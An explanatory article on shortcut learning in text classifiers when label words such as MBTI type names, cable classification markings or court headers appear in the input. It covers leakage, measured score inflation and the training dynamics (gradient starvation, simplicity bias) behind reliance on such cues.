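# Shortcut learning in text classifiers when the label's own words appear in the input, and why simple linear models can win on such data

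## What does it mean for a label's own words to appear in the input, and when is using them a mistake?

Text classification is the task of assigning a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as its topic, its tone or a trait of its author. Suppose a classifier has to identify the personality type of someone whose forum post begins "As an INTJ, I ...". The correct label is INTJ, one of the 16 types in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that is popular online but has a poor reputation among personality psychologists. Each type combines four either-or choices: introversion or extraversion (I/E), intuition or sensing (N/S), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P). The classifier might infer the type from the way introverted, analytical people write, if their writing is distinctive, or it might just find the letters "INTJ" in the post.

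A widely used public dataset contains many posts of this kind. It holds 50 posts from each of about 8,600 members of Personality Café, a personality theory forum. In *Text speaks louder*, Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025) trained BERT, a neural network for language, to predict each of the four letter pairs from these posts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. They then masked the type names and type letters, replacing them with a neutral placeholder, and trained the network again. This changed 1.6% of the words, and the AUC for introversion against extraversion fell from 0.739 to 0.596. More than half of the network's advantage over guessing had come from the masked words. When they masked the same share of randomly chosen words instead, a comparison called a random-mask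 control, the AUC fell only to 0.729, so general damage to the text does not explain the larger drop.

A label word is a word or phrase in the input that names the correct class, such as "INTJ" here. The intended concept is the property the classifier should recognise, which here is personality as it shows in someone's writing. Whether using the label word is a mistake depends on what people want the classifier for.

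### How a classifier learns, and what a test score measures

A classifier uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each class from the text, and outputs the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors on texts with known labels. The intended concept enters this procedure only through the examples, and using any other feature of the text that happens to correlate with the label will also reduce errors.

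Researchers set aside part of the labelled data before training, 10% in the case of Saeteros and colleagues, and measure how often the classifier is right on it. This accuracy means little unless it is compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tabulated the same forum data, in which about 77% of the writers are introverts, so always answering "introvert" would be right about 77% of the time. BERT's accuracy on that letter pair was 83.4% with the type names in place and 76.4% without them, so without the names it roughly matched the baseline.

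Researchers usually set test data aside by splitting one collection at random, so the test posts come from the same forum as the training posts and contain type names just as often. A classifier that finds the letters can then get the same score as one that recognises the personality. To tell them apart, researchers need a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. One way to create such a shift is held-out phrasing, which means using test examples that express the same classes but have wordings, templates or sources absent from training.

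### A tally of words and a sequence of tokens

Two families of classifier recur in the research on label words, and they take in a text differently.

The older and simpler family works on a bag of words, which is a tally of how often each word occurs, without regard to order. Most versions then adjust the tally by a scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to words found in few documents. In its plainest form the value of a word w in a document d is

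TF-IDF(w, d) = count of w in d × log(N / number of documents containing w)

where N is the number of documents in the collection. A word that occurs in every document gets log 1, which is zero. A word that occurs in one document out of a hundred gets log 100, or about 4.6, for each occurrence. "The" therefore all but vanishes, while an uncommon string such as "INTJ" stands out.

A linear model multiplies each of these values by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine are linear models that differ mainly in how training chooses the weights. For 16 classes, the model computes 16 sums and picks the largest. Because the tally discards word order, "I am an INTJ, not an ENFP" and "I am an ENFP, not an INTJ" are the same input to such a model. Also counting pairs of neighbouring words restores some of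 the order, but only over short distances.

A transformer such as BERT reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, so a rare string like "INTJ" may become two or more tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of attention layers. Each layer updates a token's numbers with information from the tokens on both sides, so the same word ends up with different numbers in different sentences. BERT's developers first trained it on a large body of general text by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the network fill them in. To fine-tune it for a task, a researcher adds a small linear classifier on top and continues training on labelled examples.

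A transformer can therefore, in principle, distinguish the two sentences about INTJ and ENFP, but training does not require it to. The fall in BERT's AUC under masking is good evidence that a network able to use context can still depend on a handful of type names.

### Printed labels, proxies and legitimate evidence

A word can predict a class for quite different reasons, and the size of its weight does not show which one applies.

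In the simplest case, the label is printed in the text, as it is in court decisions. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) builds classification tasks from the public court registries of five European countries. France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, puts its name at the top of its decisions, and a Polish judgment carries the heading WYROK, which means "judgment". To measure how well such words predict the label, Ovcharov used a keyword scan, which searches the opening of the document for the class names and outputs the one it finds, without using a model. On a task with two forms of Dutch court document, the scan was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common class.

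A proxy reveals the class without naming it. The Dutch task separates court rulings from advisory opinions, and the Procurator General's office issues every opinion, so the office's name reveals the class even when the word for "opinion" is masked. The prefix of a Lithuanian case number is a similar clue to the type of case. Such words and codes are label-revealing tokens, and the personality forum has many of them. Li and colleagues list technical shorthand such as "Te", for extroverted thinking, and scores that members post from other personality tests. After Saeteros and colleagues masked the MBTI names, one of the strongest remaining signs of extraversion was "7w6", a code from the Enneagram, another personality theory that forum members discuss.

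Other proxies come from habits in how people write. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of film reviews in which the name "Spielberg" appears mostly alongside praise. A classifier trained on such reviews may treat the name itself as praise.

Some words predict the class because they are part of what puts the text in that class. One of the beer reviews that Zhou and colleagues use calls the drink's mouthfeel "awful", and the label is negative. A classifier that gives "awful" a large negative weight has learned something true about reviews. Zhou and colleagues also inserted the word "honestly" into restaurant and business reviews, with a probability that rose with the rating. In the strongest version, they added it to all five-star reviews and never to one-star reviews. The inserted word predicts a high rating very well but expresses no opinion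 of the business.

It is not always clear whether using such words is a mistake. The words "feel" and "love" are among those that mark the "feeling" type on the personality forum. They fit the theory, and a psychologist could take them as genuine signs of a person who attends to emotion. But Saeteros and colleagues point out that people who know they belong to the "feeling" type may borrow the vocabulary of its description. We cannot tell from the word counts alone which explanation is right.

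### The availability test

One question sorts most of these cases: will the word be there, with the same meaning, when someone puts the classifier to use?

The reasoning comes from work on leakage, a general problem in machine learning. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, illustrate "legitimately" with a model that predicted high blood pressure and included the patient's use of blood-pressure drugs as an input. That information does not exist yet for a new patient without a diagnosis, and if the patient already takes the drugs, the prediction is trivial. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, describes a similar flaw in a commercial tool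 for predicting sepsis, whose inputs included the use of antibiotics. Kapoor and Narayanan decline to give a fixed list of illegitimate features, arguing that the judgement requires knowledge of the field and varies with the problem.

Under the availability test, label leakage is information about the label that is in the input but will be missing or unreliable when the classifier is in use. A label word may or may not meet this definition. Some researchers use the term more broadly, for any text that reveals its label. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for instance, applies it to case descriptions that mention the statute a model has to predict, and masks every number in the descriptions as a remedy. The broader definition is simple to apply, but the narrower one is more useful because it doesn't exclude good evidence.

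Suppose an office receives court documents and must send each to the right department according to its form. The title at the top names the form, and it will be there in next year's documents too because, as Ovcharov observes, a decision ordinarily states which court issued it and what form it takes. A classifier can therefore legitimately rely on the title, though a keyword scan might do as well for less money. The same title becomes leakage when a researcher presents the score as a measure of how well a model understands law. Even for routing, the office would have to check that the words keep their meaning, since a ruling on appeal may also name the lower court whose decision it reviews.

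Using the label's own words is a mistake when a classifier has to find sensitive documents that nobody has marked, because those documents won't contain the markings. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published, each with an official classification. Many cables repeat that classification in the body, as a "(C)" or "(S)" in front of a paragraph or in a sentence stating that the cable is secret. Logistic regression on TF-IDF values reached 99.0% accuracy on the raw cables and 86.3% on a corpus of 16,000 cables without the markings. The cleaned corpus is a sample with adjusted class counts, so the markings may not account for the whole gap of nearly 13 points. Relying on them would still be a mistake for this task if their effect were smaller. A mail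 filter that only has to stop marked documents from leaving the building, however, should look for "(S)".

Zainab and colleagues removed the markings but left related words in ordinary sentences, such as those in a cable about nuclear confidentiality agreements. These words pass the test because an unmarked document on the same subject would also contain them.

Whether using the label's words is a mistake can also depend on when the text was written. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) concerns models that predict the outcome of claims before the UK Employment Tribunal from texts written after the decision. Some of these texts contain phrases such as "judgment for claimant". A worker who wants to know a claim's chances before the hearing has no such text to give the model.

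Whether a classifier should use the words "As an INTJ" in a post depends on its purpose. If a forum wants to tag members by the type they declare, the declaration is fair evidence. It is leakage if an employer or a psychologist wants to infer personality from ordinary writing, which seldom includes such a declaration. In the samples that Li and colleagues cleaned by hand, label leakage affected about 31% of the material from the forum dataset and under 1% of that from Twitter. *Is Personality Prediction Possible Based on Reddit Comments?* (2024) used data largely from Reddit communities about the MBTI, and masked the type so that comments such as "I am [type]" could not supply the answer.

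"The same meaning" needs a fairly strict reading: the word must keep indicating the same thing about the class. Spielberg's name will still refer to Spielberg in future reviews, but it will be associated with praise only as long as critics like his films. Treating a word as safe is therefore a prediction, which can turn out wrong even for a word that looks safe today, for example if a court redesigns its title page.

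### Annotation artifacts and shortcut learning

Concern about such clues in language data grew sharply in 2018, with a task whose inputs don't contain the labels. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers had shown premises to crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on words and word pairs from the hypotheses alone. The task should be close to impossible without the premise, but the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

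The workers' writing habits left patterns that Gururangan and colleagues called annotation artifacts. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were more common in contradictions, since negating a sentence is a quick way to contradict it. "Animal" and "outdoors" were more common in hypotheses that followed from the premise, since a vaguer statement is a safe inference. The fault lies in the distribution of the examples. Gururangan and colleagues stressed that an artifact does not make any single example wrong, and that "animal" does follow from "dog". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also succeed on sentences written by language models.

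In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped findings like these from language, vision and other fields under one name. A shortcut, in their account, is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, where the intended concept no longer appears with its usual cue. Their smallest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes switched corners, because it had learned position rather than shape.

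Geirhos and colleagues list several earlier names for shortcut learning, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. They contributed an account of how shortcuts differ from the other rules a model might learn. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others overfit, meaning they work on the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both, and only data that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish it from the intended rule.

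## How do label words get into datasets, and how much do they raise scores?

A shortcut works on both training and test data only if its cue appears throughout the dataset. Paying people to read and label thousands of documents is expensive, so researchers look for labels that already exist. Label words often become the cue because these existing labels often appear in the text too.

### Labels copied from the document

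Archives and registries save researchers the work of labelling, since an official has already classified each document and the classification is in a catalogue field. Officials tend to write the classification in the document as well. The WikiLeaks collection that Zainab and colleagues used holds 251,287 US diplomatic cables, each with one of seven official classifications. Their program saved each cable's text and classification separately, but the text still included the copies of the classification that the cable's writer had typed into the body.

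Documents from court registries can also contain their own labels. Ovcharov found this in all 1,000 documents of a Lithuanian set. Stripping the headers reduced the number to 58 and lowered the accuracy of a keyword scan from 75% to 49%. Labels can also appear in the running text. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* reports statute numbers in case descriptions from two datasets, ILSI and ECtHR_B. A description of a case that no court has discussed yet would not contain these numbers.

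### Labels that writers supply

Researchers who build datasets of personality types rely on people who state their own type. Gjurković and Šnajder (2018) collected types from flairs, the short texts that Reddit users can display beside their names. A simple search for the 16 type names was not good enough, because it would match both "to Infjnity and Beyond", which declares an INFJ, and "KentJude", which contains the letters ENTJ by accident. Some types were also rare, with 16 ESFJ users and 23 ESTJ users, so Gjurković and Šnajder searched the comments for statements of the form "I am an ESFJ" and added the people who had written them.

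For those extra users, the sentence that supplied the label was part of their own writing, so a classifier trained on the raw comments could have used it. Gjurković and Šnajder therefore prepared a cleaned version, MBTI9k, with the comments of 9,111 users. They deleted everything posted in 122 communities about personality types (7.1% of all comments) and replaced type names and related jargon elsewhere with placeholders. The Personality Café forum dataset doesn't come with a cleaned version, so each research group has to decide what to remove.

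A language model that writes a document to order is also given the label in advance. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a test collection for library cataloguing, built from 62,899 documents written by language models. Each of the newer documents was written from a specification listing a subject, a genre, an audience and other properties, and the subject later served as a label. Bommarito rejected documents that stated their own catalogue labels. The first version of the check flagged 15% to 20% of documents, mostly by mistake, because it counted any use of a label's words, and a text about agriculture can hardly avoid the word "agriculture". Bommarito then restricted the check to places where a label is explicitly given, such as a heading or a catalogue code in parentheses, and it flagged 2.48% of the earlier documents and under 0.5% of the newer ones.

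### Labels assigned by a hashtag or a phrase

Researchers can also choose a word first and collect the texts that contain it. This is a form of distant supervision, which means labelling training data automatically from some indicator in the text. Every example of the class then contains a label word, so a keyword scan of the raw data would always match the assigned label.

Research on sarcasm has often used hashtags as labels. *‘Who would have thought of that!’* (2016) labels tweets with #sarcasm or #sarcastic as sarcastic, those with #happy or #excited as positive, and those with #sad or #angry as negative, then deletes these hashtags from its 166,955 tweets. *#SarcasmDetection is soooo general! Towards a Domain-Independent Approach for Detecting Sarcasm* (2018) keeps only tweets that end with the hashtag, because a tweet with #sarcasm in the middle of a sentence is usually about sarcasm.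 It also leaves out replies and tweets with links, because their hashtags may refer to something outside the tweet.

Deleting the hashtag stops a classifier from using it but doesn't correct wrong labels. *iSarcasm* (2019) gives the example "#sarcasm annoys me!", which labelling by hashtag would count as sarcastic, and points out that any tweet without the hashtag would count as sincere. It also suggests that some people may add the hashtag because readers would otherwise miss the sarcasm. Deleting the hashtag from such a tweet leaves text that looks sincere but is labelled sarcastic.

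Using hashtags as labels works best when the hashtag repeats what the rest of the tweet already shows. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) tested this on tweets for or against a given target, such as a politician. It gave each test tweet the stance its original hashtag suggested and compared this with the tweet's actual label. The hashtags scored 68.3 out of 100, so they were a useful but unreliable guide to stance.

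*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studies gender bias in systems that identify people's occupations. Its researchers searched a large archive of web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, which served as the label. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations. This produced 397,340 short biographies, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers, without any labelling by hand.

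They then withheld the first sentence of every biography, since the label had come from there. Their invented example begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The classifier has to predict "nurse" from the rest, which mentions a degree from Lehigh University and experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. Those phrases are fair evidence of the occupation. This rule needs no list of forbidden words, but if a later sentence called Nancy "a nurse with ten years' experience", the input would still contain the label word.

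### Headers and source names

The text around a document can reveal its class without naming the class. The best-known case is 20 Newsgroups, a dataset that beginners in machine learning often use for practice. It contains about 18,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups, and each post's label is the group where it appeared. Many posts still have their headers, the sender's signature and quotations from earlier messages.

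An example in *Real world datasets*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, measures how much these extras raise scores. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the probabilities of individual words in each class as if the words were independent, on four groups about atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. The score is macro-F1, the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a small class counts as much as a large one. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the classifier's answers for that class that are right, and recall, the share of the class's texts that it finds.

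The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.882 on complete test posts and 0.773 on the same posts without their headers, signatures and quotations. A new classifier trained without these extras did no better, scoring 0.770, so the extras had not prevented the first classifier from learning about the topics. They had added about 0.11 to its score when the test posts also contained them.

A second example, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, lists the words that contributed most to a linear model's predictions for each newsgroup. For atheism, the top five included "keith" and "caltech", because a participant called Keith had a Caltech e-mail address that other members' posts quoted. Both words reveal the label by identifying someone who happened to post in the group, and have nothing to do with atheism. They dropped out of the top five after headers, signatures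 and quoted text were removed. scikit-learn still keeps this text by default, partly because its filter is imperfect.

News collections have a similar weakness when the label describes the publisher. NELA-GT-2019 contains 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources. Each article has its source's label of "reliable", "mixed" or "unreliable", which combines ratings from seven fact-checking websites. A classifier can therefore predict the label by recognising the source, without judging whether the article is true. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers tested this in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, using equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles so that guessing would be right half the time. They first split the articles at random, which put the same sources in the training and test data, and then split them so that no source appeared in both.

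Logistic regression was right 83.75% of the time when the training and test data shared sources, and 74.48% when the test sources were unseen. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell further, from 91.3% to 75.4%. The features with the largest weights in the logistic regression included "tass", "ap" and "natural news", all names of news outlets. These names may not explain the whole drop, because the unseen outlets would also have had their own style and subjects.

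Removing a source name can change little, as a second news collection shows. The ISOT corpus of "fake and real news" contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The corpus also has a separate subject field, and the two classes never share a value in it. For example, real political stories come under "politicsNews" and fake ones under "politics". A classifier given only this field was right every time.

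Using just the titles and articles, logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.9935. When Verma removed the name "Reuters", the score dropped by only 0.49 percentage points. Removing duplicate articles, which had put copies of 19% of the test documents in the training data, lowered it by 0.70 points, and both steps together lowered it by 1.21. Verma then deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights and still got 0.926. Reuters articles name weekdays and attribute statements with "said", while the other outlets' pages mention videos and image credits, so the classifier could tell the publishers apart in many other ways.

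The fall in score after removing a word therefore measures how well the remaining text can replace it. A classifier may depend heavily on a word and still lose little without it if it can learn to use a substitute during training, so a small fall is not evidence that the classifier had learned the intended concept.

### Three kinds of marking in the diplomatic cables

In the diplomatic cables, the text left after removing the label words was a much poorer substitute for them. Zainab and colleagues grouped the seven official classifications into two classes. They counted "unclassified" cables, including those for official use only, as non-sensitive, and everything from "limited official use" to "secret" as sensitive. They then deleted three kinds of marking from the text.

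Two kinds were the sentences that state the classification and the paragraph codes, which include "(C)", "(S)", "(U)" for unclassified and "(SBU)" for sensitive but unclassified. The last kind consisted of distribution notices that recurred throughout a document, such as "Sensitive But Unclassified, Not for Internet Distribution". A cable with this notice presumably belongs to the non-sensitive class, even though the notice begins with "Sensitive". A crude search for "sensitive" would misclassify the cable, while a classifier can learn from the examples which class the phrase indicates.

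Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 99.0% on the raw cables to 86.26% on the cleaned ones, and its F1 score fell from 99.0% to 86.83%. Zainab and colleagues do not give the class balance of the raw cables, so there is no majority baseline for comparison with the 99.0% accuracy. In the cleaned corpus, 8,387 of the 16,000 cables are sensitive, so always answering "sensitive" would be right 52.4% of the time.

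A score of 86% is far above that baseline, so the cleaned text still contains a good deal of information about the class. Zainab and colleagues compared six models on the cleaned text using five-fold cross-validation. The F1 scores below weight each class by its size.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision, sensitive class | Recall, sensitive class | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.14% | 92.21% | 86.66% | 89.33% |
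| ELECTRA | 88.57% | 90.70% | 87.24% | 88.90% |
| Support vector machine + TF-IDF | 86.35% | 87.16% | 86.74% | 86.95% |
| Logistic regression + TF-IDF | 86.26% | 87.25% | 86.41% | 86.83% |
| RoBERTa | 85.85% | 86.45% | 86.57% | 86.51% |
| Naive Bayes + TF-IDF | 83.91% | 83.48% | 86.40% | 84.92% |

ELECTRA and RoBERTa are transformers like BERT, but trained differently on general text. BERT was the most accurate model, 2.8 points ahead of the best linear one, but RoBERTa did slightly worse than both linear models. The lead over ELECTRA is uncertain because Zainab and colleagues report it as 2.25 points of accuracy in their discussion but 0.57 in their table.

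The six models differ even less in recall, which would matter most to an office that wants to catch sensitive cables. They all found between 86% and 88% of them, and BERT did better because it raised fewer false alarms. The transformers read only the first 256 tokens of each cable, and half of the sensitive cables had 276 words or more, so the comparison may understate what a transformer could do with the full text.

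Cleaning did not remove the difference in length between the classes. The median sensitive cable had 276 words and the median non-sensitive one had 64. Zainab and colleagues tried a classifier that used only length and report that it was much less accurate than all six models, but they give no figure. Length may therefore explain some of the 86%, but not all of it. If officials write longer cables about sensitive subjects, new cables will differ in length too, so length would pass the availability test and relying on it would not be a problem.

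### Sixteen names on the personality forum

The personality forum data allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison because the same people can appear in both versions. Choong and Varathan (2021), in *Predicting judging-perceiving of Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) in online social forum*, studied the judging/perceiving pair, which earlier researchers had found the hardest to predict. They copied the posts, removed the 16 type names from the copy, and trained five classifiers on each version. Both versions had 8,637 users after they excluded people with very little text.

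The classifiers received several kinds of input. Some were counts of words and of sequences of up to three words. Others were counts of two- and three-character fragments. A third kind came from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a commercial program that measures how often a writer uses words from psychological and grammatical categories, such as words about work or leisure. The combined set had 6,078 features, and it gave these results:

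| Classifier | Accuracy with names | Accuracy without | Macro-F1 with names | Macro-F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 81.68% | 66.26% | 80.77% | 63.83% |
| Support vector machine | 80.13% | 64.04% | 79.21% | 62.84% |
| Random forest | 78.14% | 62.01% | 75.04% | 45.84% |
| Complement naive Bayes | 75.58% | 61.22% | 74.57% | 60.27% |
| Logistic regression | 69.19% | 59.28% | 68.10% | 58.04% |

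LightGBM builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A random forest trains many trees separately and combines their votes. Both can use combinations of features that a linear model cannot.

Of the 8,637 users, 5,220 had a "perceiving" type, so the majority baseline is 60.4%. LightGBM scored 21 points above this baseline when the posts included the 16 type names, but only 6 points above it when they were removed, so more than 70% of its advantage depended on those words. Removing them also cut the support vector machine's advantage by over 80% and left logistic regression slightly below the baseline.

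With only the counts of two- and three-character sequences, LightGBM was right 81.66% of the time when the names were left in, almost exactly as often as with the combined features, and 63.77% of the time when they were removed. Fragments such as "ntj" evidently still identify "INTJ", because ordinary English words seldom contain them.

By contrast, removing the type names barely changed the scores when the classifiers used only LIWC features. LightGBM fell from 57.40% to 57.08%, and none of the other four classifiers changed by more than 0.2 points. This is probably because LIWC's dictionary has no category for type names, so they never reached the classifier. The scores were close to the baseline or below it from the start, so their stability doesn't show that LIWC captures personality itself. The best score, 60.69% for the random forest, was 0.3 points above always answering "perceiving".

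Published results on this dataset are hard to compare when some researchers remove the names and others don't. Choong and Varathan found that only one of five earlier studies mentioned removing them. That study reported 65.7% for judging/perceiving, close to LightGBM's score without the names. The two highest scores among the other four were 76.25% and 78.80%. A reader who didn't know about the names would conclude that the higher-scoring methods were better at recognising personality. However, the studies that didn't mention removal didn't all score high, since one reported only 67.2%.

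The remaining 6 points of LightGBM's advantage may not be due to personality either, because Choong and Varathan removed only the type names, and Li and colleagues found plenty of other jargon in this kind of data that reveals a writer's type. But a weak result on one forum doesn't rule out traces of a person's type in their writing. Gjurković and Šnajder reported macro-F1 scores between 67% and 82% for the four letter pairs on the cleaned Reddit data. They had more than 1,000 words from each person and also used records of users' activity on the site, so their scores don't measure the effect of text alone.

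### Why accuracy can understate the inflation

The judging/perceiving pair is fairly balanced, which helps make the effect of the names visible. When one class is much larger than the other, a classifier can rely on a label word just as much while the word changes its accuracy far less.

Suppose the smaller class makes up a share p of the documents. A label word appears in a share r of that class and nowhere else, and the classifier has learned nothing except this word. It chooses the smaller class when it finds the word and the larger class otherwise, so

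accuracy = (1 − p) + p × r

The first term is the majority baseline, and p × r is what the label word adds. If the word appears in half of the smaller class, it raises accuracy from 50% to 75% when the classes are equal in size, and from 90% to 95% when the smaller class is a tenth of the data. Both classifiers can only detect the word, although the second has higher accuracy and its score seems less inflated.

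Macro-F1 makes the difference easier to see because it gives the small class equal weight. In the example where the smaller class is one tenth of the data, always predicting the larger class gives a macro-F1 of 0.47, and adding the label word raises it to 0.82, a gain of 35 points compared with 5 points of accuracy. *Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection* (2021), which deletes every word that matches a personality label from the forum posts, uses macro-F1 for this reason.

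About 23% of users on the same forum are extraverts, so under the formula, even a label word that appeared in every extravert's posts could add at most 23 points of accuracy for the extravert/introvert pair. Removing the type names lowered BERT's score on this pair by 7 points, enough to erase its entire gain over the baseline.

Macro-F1 also needs a baseline. For judging/perceiving, always answering "perceiving" gives a macro-F1 of about 38%. Without the type names, the random forest had an accuracy of 62.01% but a macro-F1 of only 45.84%, so it must have answered "perceiving" for most people. Logistic regression had a lower accuracy, 59.28%, but a higher macro-F1, 58.04%. The random forest ranks higher by accuracy, although it had mostly learned which answer was more common.

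## Why does training settle on the label word instead of the concept?

Training reduces a classifier's errors by lowering the loss, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels of the training texts. Using either the label word or the concept can lower the loss, so which one training settles on depends on how much each lowers it and how quickly.

### A worked example with two features

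Suppose a classifier has to sort texts into two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. It uses two features:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The label-word feature, x₁, is +1 if the text names the positive class and −1 if it names the negative one, and it is correct 95% of the time. The concept feature, x₂, is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is correct 80% of the time. It is smaller and less reliable because the evidence for the concept is spread over many words. Within each class, the errors of the two features are independent.

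Logistic regression uses the log loss, which for one text is

loss = log(1 + exp(−y × score))

This is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign. The gradient is the rate at which the average loss changes as each weight changes, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The push on a weight wⱼ is

push on wⱼ = average of r × y × xⱼ, where r = 1 / (1 + exp(y × score))

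The residual r is the probability the classifier still gives to the wrong class. When the classifier is already confident in the right answer for a text, r is near zero, so that text barely changes any weight, whichever feature produced the answer.

Both weights start at zero, so every residual is 0.5. The average of y × x₁ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the push on the label word's weight is 0.45. For the concept, the average is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30, so the push is 0.15. The label word's weight therefore initially grows three times as fast as the concept's. In the table, the label word's weight increases while the concept's weight stays at zero, to isolate the effect of the label word.

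| Weight on label word | Average residual | Push on label word | Push on concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.219 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.157 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| 2.94 | 0.095 | 0.000 | 0.029 |

When the label word's weight reaches 2.94, the classifier gives a probability of 95% to the class that word names. The label word is right in 95% of texts, so the push on its weight is now zero. The push on the concept's weight has fallen by 81%, although the concept is as informative as at the start. Half of the remaining push comes from the 5% of texts in which the label word is wrong. Without those texts, the label word's weight would keep growing and the push on the concept's weight would shrink towards zero.

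With enough further steps, the concept's weight would climb to its best value, 2.77, where it adds or subtracts 1.39. But the label word adds or subtracts 2.94, so it determines the answer whenever the two features disagree. The fully trained classifier therefore gives the same answers as a keyword scan, so learning the concept has not improved its accuracy. Following the label word is the best policy on the training data, because the label word is right in 83% of the texts where the two features disagree.

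### A shortcut can beat a perfect feature

In the worked example, the model relies on the label word partly because that word is the more accurate feature. But logistic regression can rely on a shortcut even when a perfect feature is available, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). They trained a model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input, either +1 or −1, always gave the right answer. The shortcut was ten times as large but right only 90% of the time, and the other 298 inputs were random noise. The model got every training example right, but on test data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

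When a linear model can separate the training classes, gradient descent on the log loss moves towards the solution with the smallest weights that still puts every example a fixed margin away from the boundary. A feature that is ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. The model used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions from their random noise, which took smaller weights overall than using the perfect feature. Its training loss had fallen to about one billionth, so stopping too early was not the reason. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that the reliance on shortcuts persisted when they controlled the margin, so the preference for small weights can't be the only major cause.

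A bag of words could provide similar conditions. Its thousands of columns let a model memorise exceptions, and TF-IDF gives an uncommon string such as "INTJ" a large value.

### Gradient starvation

The shrinking training signal for the concept is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The paper considers two features that occur in only one class. The first appears in every example of that class, and the second appears in only some. A network trained on this data does not become confident about an example that has only the second feature, even though that feature never occurs in the other class.

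Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for neural networks in *Gradient Starvation*. Their theorem covers two classes, two features whose learning interacts, and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights during training. Under these conditions, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The result describes the end of training with a penalty on large weights, so training longer would not undo the effect.

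If a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow, a network that follows the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so it has no errors left from which to learn chess. Much like the red arrow, a label word in the input can let a classifier give the right answer without learning the concept.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network's accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while a network that saw only grey images reached 73.0% in the test. This result alone is weak evidence of starvation, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The digit's shape could match the label at most 75% of the time, so colour was the better predictor in training. There is stronger evidence from a second run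 on the same training images, in which they changed the loss to penalise large scores, which keeps the residuals from vanishing. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, although they used the test conditions to tune the penalty.

### Simplicity bias

Starvation explains how a feature learned early holds back the others, but not which feature a network learns early. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks learn the simplest feature first. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. A label word needs only one piece, a threshold on its count, whereas a concept that depends on combinations of words may need many.

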